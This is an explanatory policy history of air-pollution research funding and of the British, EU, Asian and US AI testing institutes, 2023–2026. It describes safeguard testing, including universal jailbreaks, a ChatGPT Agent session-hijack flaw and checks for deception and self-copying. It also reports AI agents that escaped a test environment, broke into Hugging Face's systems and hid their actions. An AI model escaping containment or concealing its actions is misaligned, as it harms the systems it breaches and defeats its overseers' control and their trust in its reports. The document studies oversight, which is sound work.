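The reanalysis appeared after the 1997 limits had taken effect on paper, so it could not have led to them. It mainly made the two studies much harder to dismiss when the EPA next reviewed the limits. A federal appeals court upheld the 1997 limits in 2002. The EPA cited the reanalysis, along with many newer studies, when it tightened the daily limit in 2006. It lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, by which time it had far more evidence. In November 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked a court to throw out the 2024 limit.

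Later research supported the original findings. Lepeule (2012), in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, followed the Six Cities participants until 2009 and found that deaths rose by 14 per cent for every 10 micrograms, the same as in the reanalysis. But Moolgavkar, who had helped oversee the reanalysis, went on to question the statistical models. In 2018 the EPA proposed to stop basing major rules on studies whose underlying data were not public, unless its head granted an exemption. The proposal could have ruled out these two studies. The version it adopted in January 2021 only gave such studies less weight, and a court struck it down within weeks.

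### When shared funding earns trust

Research with two sponsors is more convincing than research with one mainly when the sponsors want different answers. The EPA would have welcomed evidence for its limits and many companies evidence against them, so each had reason to watch for bias towards the other. American tobacco companies had also paid for research on their product through a joint body from 1954, but they all wanted the same answer, and their lawyers helped choose some of the projects.

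Before anyone knew what the analysts would find, Harvard, the Cancer Society and the institute agreed on who would have access to the data and how the results would be released. If the institute had recruited Krewski's team after seeing a preliminary result, the losing side could have blamed the choice of analysts.

The arrangement is weaker on questions that neither sponsor wants studied. Sponsors can't veto a study, but they help set the five-year plan and might both prefer to leave such questions out. The institute's sponsors also don't represent everyone a rule affects. Its core industrial sponsors make vehicles and engines, but the owners of coal-fired power stations, a major source of fine particles, had at least as much at stake in 1997.

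The EPA's grant for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry's contribution stayed at about $5.3 million, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025*. The EPA still supplied more than half of the institute's $13.3 million total revenue because it paid another $5.1 million for separate research on energy, mostly oil and gas production.

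In September 2025 the EPA awarded the institute $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a database of federal awards. That is $3 million a year, compared with $5 million a year under the 2015–2020 grant described in the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018). The new money comes from the EPA office that writes air pollution rules, because the agency was closing its research office. If industry keeps paying its current amount, the EPA will provide a little over a third of the core funding instead of half.

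The committees still choose and review the studies, so the institute's findings will not necessarily favour industry. But when a result suits the car makers, critics will now find it easier to question who paid. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025. That left it with net assets of $5.9 million, and donors had restricted the use of nearly two-thirds of that.

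## Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts abroad, 2023–2026

In November 2023 the British government founded an institute to test the most capable AI models, if possible before their release. Developers do not have to submit models or act on the results, but several have submitted models and fixed serious flaws that the institute found. In September 2026 the American government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, and British law gave the institute no power to demand earlier access.

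### Why Britain founded a testing body

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Britain planned to leave AI to its existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection. None of them oversaw the development of AI models. In 2023 the government gave a new taskforce £100 million and recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, around the time of a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park.

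The founding paper was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It argued that most testing took place inside the leading companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. National security tests also need secret knowledge that only governments have. The department thought governments needed to understand the technology better to write good rules.

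The paper stated that the institute was "not a regulator". The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The department had a scientific reason for this caution, since it warned that tests might fail to find the limits of what a model could do. An official certificate can mislead people when the tests behind it are weak, as the polio vaccine licences of 1955 did. But the department could have asked Parliament for a right to test models without issuing certificates. It relied on companies' consent instead, which suited a government that wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

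No Act of Parliament defines the institute's job, so a minister can change it with an announcement. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The founding paper had also promised tests for bias and discrimination, but the government said the renamed institute would not focus on bias. The American workplace research institute NIOSH has firmer protection because Congress created it and set its duties by law.

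### How the institute tests a model

Before testing a model, the institute has to agree terms with its developer. The model usually stays on the developer's computers, and the institute's staff send it prompts remotely. For some tests they also ask for a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be able to do so, and someone may later find a way round the refusal.

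Staff then test what the model can do. In a typical hacking test, they hide a code on a practice network and see whether the model can break in and read it. In biology, they might compare how well novices do laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. They also look for behaviour that could make a model hard to control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself to other computers.

The results depend heavily on how much effort the testers allow. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries. A tester who gives it one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Results are also less reliable when there are few tasks. If a new model solves 18 of 50 tasks and an older one solves 14, the new model leads by 8 percentage points, but chance alone typically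 shifts such a difference by about 9 points, so the testers could not be confident that the new model was better.

A separate team attacks the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on almost any harmful question, so it is much more dangerous than a trick that works once.

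The institute sends its findings to the developer privately, ideally in time to strengthen the safeguards. It also briefs ministers and security officials. It makes only part of this work public, because a full account of a jailbreak would help people use it. It publishes summaries of some tests, general trends and research papers. In one study, published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people discussed political questions with AI models, and the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Since 2024 the institute has offered its testing software, Inspect, for free so that other laboratories can run the same tests.

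The AI Security Institute does not need permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. By the autumn of 2026 it had found that two leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use these tests to estimate how soon a dangerous ability will spread, but the tests come too late to prevent the open models' release.

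### What companies have fixed

The clearest evidence that the institute makes models safer comes from accounts that two companies published in September 2025. OpenAI let the institute attack the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software and monitoring in response to some of them. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations from the company's filters. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because blocking that one disguise would not have stopped similar ones.

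The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described this as the institute's normal way of working. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that the institute works with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used". Companies have reason to publicise this cooperation, but they are unlikely to invent embarrassing flaws in their own products.

Safeguards have also become harder to break. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the first and more than seven hours in the second, but they found one in every system they tested. Companies were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to the institute.

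Fixing a filter is a far smaller burden on a developer than postponing a release, so these cases don't show what would happen if the institute asked for a long delay. There is also no public count of the findings that companies rejected. American mine inspectors in the 1940s, by contrast, counted how many of their recommendations owners carried out, and the NTSB publicly grades each reply to its recommendations. AI developers have no legal duty to reply to the institute.

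### Research grants

The institute also funds outside research. In May 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for work on "systemic" safety, which concerns how systems such as hospitals, banks and elections can withstand the effects of AI. The first round offered about 20 projects up to £200,000 each. In March 2025 a £5 million Challenge Fund followed for research on safeguards and on keeping AI systems under control, also with grants of up to £200,000.

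The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from the British government and several partners, and by February 2026 it had £27 million. The first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Some use mathematics to study how a person can check the work of a system with more knowledge than they have. Most are too recent to have produced much that developers could use.

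These grants give the institute no power over the companies it tests. NIH could enforce its rules on gene splicing because university laboratories needed its money. The big AI developers don't need the institute's grants, and OpenAI has helped fund them, contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. Anthropic is also a partner. Company funding need not bias the research if the sponsors can't choose the projects, but no sponsor is likely to want the opposite result from the companies, as the EPA often did as a sponsor of the Health Effects Institute.

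Ties between the government and AI companies have drawn criticism in Parliament. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while staying on as chairman of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, including some of the Alignment Project. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards were in place.

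### Money, leadership and home department

In 2025 the institute advertised funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. In October 2026 the government added £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The government therefore depends on these two companies for a biosecurity programme as well as for access to the models it wants to test.

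By late 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it. The institute's position in Whitehall was unclear. By September, after Andy Burnham had become prime minister, the AI minister worked for the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But at the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

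### Access that depends on goodwill

Concern about the institute's access to models arose soon after it was founded. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee said in May 2024 that it was worried by press reports that developers were not letting the institute test some models before release, although they had agreed to this at Bletchley Park. Access improved later that year, when the institute published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that it had carried out jointly with its American counterpart, which was renamed CAISI in 2025.

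The dispute of September 2026 began with the US government, not the companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, so that American computer systems could be secured first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) added that the two companies had released three more models on 22 September and that the institute was not expected to get them either.

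The White House soon reversed its decision. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but several important models came out during it.

The institute lost access even though it had no power to punish anyone, because another government had a stronger claim on the companies. A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it can't easily compel an American company to send an unreleased model abroad against the US government's wishes. The company could choose not to launch the model in Britain.

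### The Commons committee's report of November 2026

The institute can also miss dangers that arise before a developer offers it anything to test. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, says that the agents also took steps to conceal what they had done. Onwurah asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

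In October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also began an inquiry. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how former OpenAI and Anthropic employees testified first, about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, and the institute appeared last with senior officials.

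Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which called the institute's work "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in British protection. Three of these gaps directly limit what the institute can achieve.

The institute has no statutory right to examine a model. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

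Developers also have no general duty to tell the British government when a model escapes from a test, so the institute may learn of an accident from news reports, or not at all. The committee wants mandatory incident reporting, evidence of safety before release, and independent checks on companies' claims.

Finally, nobody clearly has the power to stop a release. If the institute thinks a safeguard is too weak and the developer disagrees, the developer decides. When the US Bureau of Standards found a battery additive worthless, the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission had powers to act on its tests. No body in Britain clearly has similar powers to act on the institute's findings about a frontier model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them.

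The business committee said that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks are acceptable, and that scientists should inform those decisions. It did not want the institute to fill this gap by making the decisions itself. American scientific advisers drew a similar distinction in 1983, between risk assessment and risk management. Whoever enforces the new rules would need powers that the institute lacks, but could rely on its tests.

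The committee also proposed a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, which is useful when models change every few months. It is also vaguer, so companies would have to guess what a court would consider adequate. The committee acknowledged that no single approach would be enough, and it also wanted specific laws, rights for people harmed by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

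### The institute's letter and the government's reply

On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They wrote that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

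Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and the next day he read out its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The institute had helped put its subject at the top of the government's agenda despite having no powers. But it had needed a receptive prime minister, and a different one could have kept the letter private.

Burnham's response was mainly international. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The principles are that people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes.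 Burnham asked the companies to work with the institute and offered the institute's help to other countries. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The institute is to draft international standards for discussion at the G20. That takes it beyond research, but the standards will be voluntary unless governments write them into law. The cyber security bill that Burnham promised to pass will make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, which is different from making a developer report that its own model has escaped.

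Labour's 2024 manifesto had proposed "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025 the Labour government agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on proposals, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. In October 2026 Rough noted that the government had still not introduced such a law. It had obtained powers to make some AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

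### Should the institute become a regulator?

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator that can set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This could be faster than setting up a new regulator, because Britain has few people who can test these models and many of them already work at the institute. A new regulator would have to compete with the institute and the AI companies for staff, and might depend on the institute to explain the evidence for its first years. A single body that both tested models and enforced standards could also act immediately on a dangerous result.

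The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* instead proposes making the AI Security Institute independent of ministers and letting it develop tests and promote common standards, but not regulate. Developers now show the AI Security Institute prototypes, unfinished safeguards and versions of models with the safeguards removed, and they might share less if the same staff could fine them.

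Parliament could give the institute a right of access without the power to punish, as Congress did for mine inspectors in 1941. Companies would have to let it test models they sell in Britain, and another body would decide what to do about the results. This would deal with one of the committee's main complaints with little harm to the institute's role as a laboratory. Someone would still have to enforce the right of access, and it would not cover models that a company uses only inside its own offices abroad.

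### The EU AI Office

The European Union put its experts and its enforcers in the same office. The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, had more than 125 staff by 2025, including lawyers and technical specialists. It oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

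The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can release one without a licence, but must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. The office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a danger, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

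The table compares the ten gaps that the Commons committee found in Britain with the position in the EU.

| Gap in Britain | Position in the EU |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm | The Act defines systemic risk, but a voluntary code leaves developers to set their own limits |
| Legal access to models | The Commission can demand information and test models |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The code calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
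| Controls on training and internal use | Partial, because the Act mainly covers models sold in the EU |
| Safety evidence before release | Developers that follow the code send the office a safety report |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for serious incidents involving systemic-risk models |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Safeguards for open-weight release | Open models that pose systemic risk must meet the same safety duties |
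| Liability | New product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |

The AI Office shares one weakness with the old Atomic Energy Commission, because it must both regulate AI companies and help European ones grow. The conflict may matter less here because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so strict enforcement would mainly hurt companies the office does not promote. But the conflict could still make the office more lenient with a European firm.

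The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell whether they produce better information than Britain's voluntary requests. An American company that refuses the EU risks a large fine or the loss of a large market, but it may also answer a legal demand more cautiously than a researcher's question. Comparing what the same developer tells the Commission and the British institute about the same model would be especially informative.

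### South Korea, Japan and the international network

Most other countries have followed the British design of a small technical staff inside government with no power to make rules. Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within an agency that promotes information technology, and has published guides to testing AI systems. A 2025 Japanese law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but sets no penalties.

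South Korea has gone slightly further than Britain by giving its institute a basis in law. The institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research centre, and its legal basis is the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The Act separates the institute's scientists from enforcement by leaving investigations and orders to the science ministry. But the ministry has little to threaten a large company with, because fines only go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would hold off imposing them for at least a year.

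In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members ran the same tests on the same models and found that apparently small choices, such as how many steps a model may take, could change the results. American weights and measures officials began meeting in 1905 to settle a simpler version of this problem.

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done when renaming their own institutes, and described a narrower purpose. Members work on how to measure what AI systems can do, and each government decides for itself how to act on the results. That made it easier for countries with very different views on regulation to remain members. The network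 can't require a company to submit a model for testing, so its members depend on their own laws or on the developers' consent.

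## The US AI testing centre, 2023–2026

The United States founded its AI testing body in November 2023, the same month as Britain, and placed it inside NIST, the standards laboratory whose director was forced out by a Commerce Secretary in 1953. AI companies let the body test their models before release, but its findings are not binding. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force two models off the market, and the body's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

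### Three names in three years

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to carry out part of it. The institute was supposed to write guidelines for testing AI models, work on ways to identify AI-generated content and give researchers somewhere to run tests. Congress let it spend up to $10 million in 2024 but never passed a law creating it. That meant President Trump could probably have closed it on his own when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

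Instead, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that people expected CAISI to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing. Trump's AI Action Plan then gave it seventeen tasks, such as security research, comparing American and foreign AI, and writing voluntary standards. By December 2025 it had offices in San Francisco and Washington. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists projects such as measuring how well models can find and exploit software flaws or design biological molecules, how easily attackers can hijack them, and whether foreign models are politically biased.

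CAISI's budget did not grow with its list of tasks. Congress again provided up to $10 million for 2026. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the year's total to about $15 million, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer. According to the same article, the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press reported a funding ratio of about eight to one, probably because it left out the loan.

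On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. By mid-October CAISI had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Later that month Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the centre. The benchmark should help agencies judge the risks of using a model in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

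### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

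As in Britain, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, which CAISI would need for subjects such as nuclear weapon design. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through a group that CAISI convenes.

CAISI can report its findings to the developer and brief the rest of the government, but it can't delay a release or order a repair. A company can also refuse to sign an agreement. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements".

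In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But according to Transformer, the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their leading models in mid-2026 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws that were too sensitive to publish, but its smaller staff is a simpler explanation.

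Later in May, the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without saying why.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected organisations use it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI that month, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was fighting the Defense Department in court. The Commerce Secretary of 1953, by contrast, had objected to a particular test result.

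Chris Fall took over the centre. At about the same time, a senior Commerce official later said, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order mostly about protecting computer systems. It told officials to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

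The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, and the head of NIST is only one of several officials they must consult. It does not mention CAISI, which left the civilian testing centre without a defined part in the government's main testing programme. There was a reasonable case for this arrangement, since the NSA almost certainly knows more about hacking than NIST does.

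Officials also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. In a letter of 30 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish where possible. NIST later listed an item about a Chinese model released in August, so the halt was not total. However, in a letter to the Commerce Department that month, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI was still refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content.

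### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a companion model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals.

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, just like sending it abroad, so the order covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers.

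The government gave no details of its concern in the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, someone had found a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Defenders make such requests every day, although a list of flaws is just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

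Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But the government did not publish a rival account, and an official gave Axios a different reason. He said that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their systems, perhaps within weeks. If that was the main reason, the seriousness of one jailbreak mattered less than how quickly the agencies could strengthen those systems.

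The Commerce Department issued the order, but according to *Transformer*, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser. *Politico* named seven officials who weighed in on the government's response, including the head of export controls, but none from CAISI or NIST. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. Both models were available again on 1 July.

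CAISI had some involvement. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before the order. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. A report from Amazon apparently prompted the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous.

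On the public evidence, CAISI's tests hardly affected the decision. The centre's lack of enforcement powers does not explain this, because the same department had a power that could shut down both models within hours. The officials who used that power did not have to consult the testers first or explain any disagreement with them. Because CAISI did not publish its results, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored a reassuring test or acted on a worrying one.

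### Closer to the White House

Fall had also left by mid-August. The Associated Press says he resigned, while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced him out. The head of NIST became the centre's acting director while continuing to run NIST.

In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

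On 8 November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, quoted two anonymous former officials as saying the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political staff could change or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

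Both sides have a point. Fall's tests counted for little in June partly because the important conversations took place elsewhere, and testers who work for Kratsios and Cairncross may at least be included in them. But the same two men would be well placed to suppress an inconvenient result. This would be less worrying if the centre regularly published its assessments, because outside scientists could then compare them with the White House's statements.

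### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. The company had planned a general release but limited it at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the centre-left Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing because the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. The paper suggests that OpenAI agreed to the request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar argument, saying that the June order really set up an involuntary approval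 system and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved this.

The government's order describes the testing framework as voluntary and states that nothing in the section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal journal, says that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system by order alone, and that courts would quickly block one with no plausible basis in statute.

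But the disclaimer only limits what officials can do under that part of the order. It doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export-control law, as it did ten days later. Whether the framework is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic refused to pause a release and then lost two products for nearly three weeks. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch and waited less than two weeks for approval. Any developer would notice the difference, although these are only two cases and the dispute with Anthropic had other causes.

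In some ways this arrangement is worse for a company than a licence. An applicant for a reactor licence can read the rules, see the regulator's reasons and challenge them in court. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's paper, so the two assessments are not independent.

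One possible defence of the secrecy is that a published threshold for hacking ability might help a hostile government or let a developer tune its model to stay just below it. That could justify keeping the test questions secret, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the deadlines, the officials responsible or the way to appeal.

### Four proposals for reform

| Proposal | Powers | Cost | Progress |
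|---|---|---|---|
| Write the centre into law | Tests models by agreement, with no power to regulate | $20 million a year | A House committee approved a bill unanimously in June 2026 |
| Move it out of NIST | Depends on the bill, since a move alone adds none | $100 million a year in one draft | Discussion draft, plus an optional study in the committee's bill |
| Let it oversee private auditors | Licenses the auditors that developers must hire | Part of the same $100 million, besides the auditors' fees | Same discussion draft |
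| Create a separate clearinghouse | Accredits auditors and assigns them to developers | Fees from developers that opt in | Think-tank proposal of September 2026 |

The first proposal has gone furthest. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the centre a permanent list of duties and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any discussions between agencies on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. CAISI had neither right in June 2026. The bill would also let the director decide whether to publish a test.

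These protections are weaker than they look. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term, so a secretary could probably still replace a director who published more than the secretary wanted. The centre could hire no more than 15 experts at special rates of pay. The bill would authorise funding through 2032, but the centre's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law.

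Obernolte himself called $20 million a year insufficient. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer reports that a House rule was also an obstacle to anything above $20 million.

The most serious objection is to a confidentiality clause. If a company gave the centre information, no government in the United States could use it to regulate that company's related activities. The clause is meant to encourage companies to be open with the centre, just as a tank maker might confide in a laboratory but not in an inspector. But the centre might find a dangerous flaw in a model that a developer had submitted for testing. If courts decided that the clause covered test results, the Commerce Department might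 be barred from acting on the finding, though it could still act on weaker evidence, such as a tip from a rival company.

### Moving the centre or giving it auditors to supervise

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. One section would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead. They worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department also has secure laboratories and experience with weapons secrets.

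Moving the centre to the Energy Department would not by itself have changed what happened in June, when the White House made the decision and the Commerce Department carried it out. The Energy Department has its own supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it might not be more willing to offend them. The centre could also lose the benefit of NIST's reputation for measurement. The draft bill would also override many state AI laws, which Transformer says almost ended its chances in the Congress of 2025–26. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

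The centre probably needs more money wherever it is housed. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have a small, heavily protected computing facility, because some tests require a copy of the model, which foreign spies would want to steal. Its director would be the president's main adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior officials. The proposal also recommends that the White House consider whether the centre needs a legal right to examine models and demand documents, similar to the powers of accident investigators at the NTSB.

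Under the Great American AI Act, the centre would license private organisations to audit AI developers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Using private auditors would spread the work among more people than the government could easily recruit. However, an auditor might be lenient with a client that pays it and can replace it. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem when it relied on Boeing's employees to check the 737 MAX.

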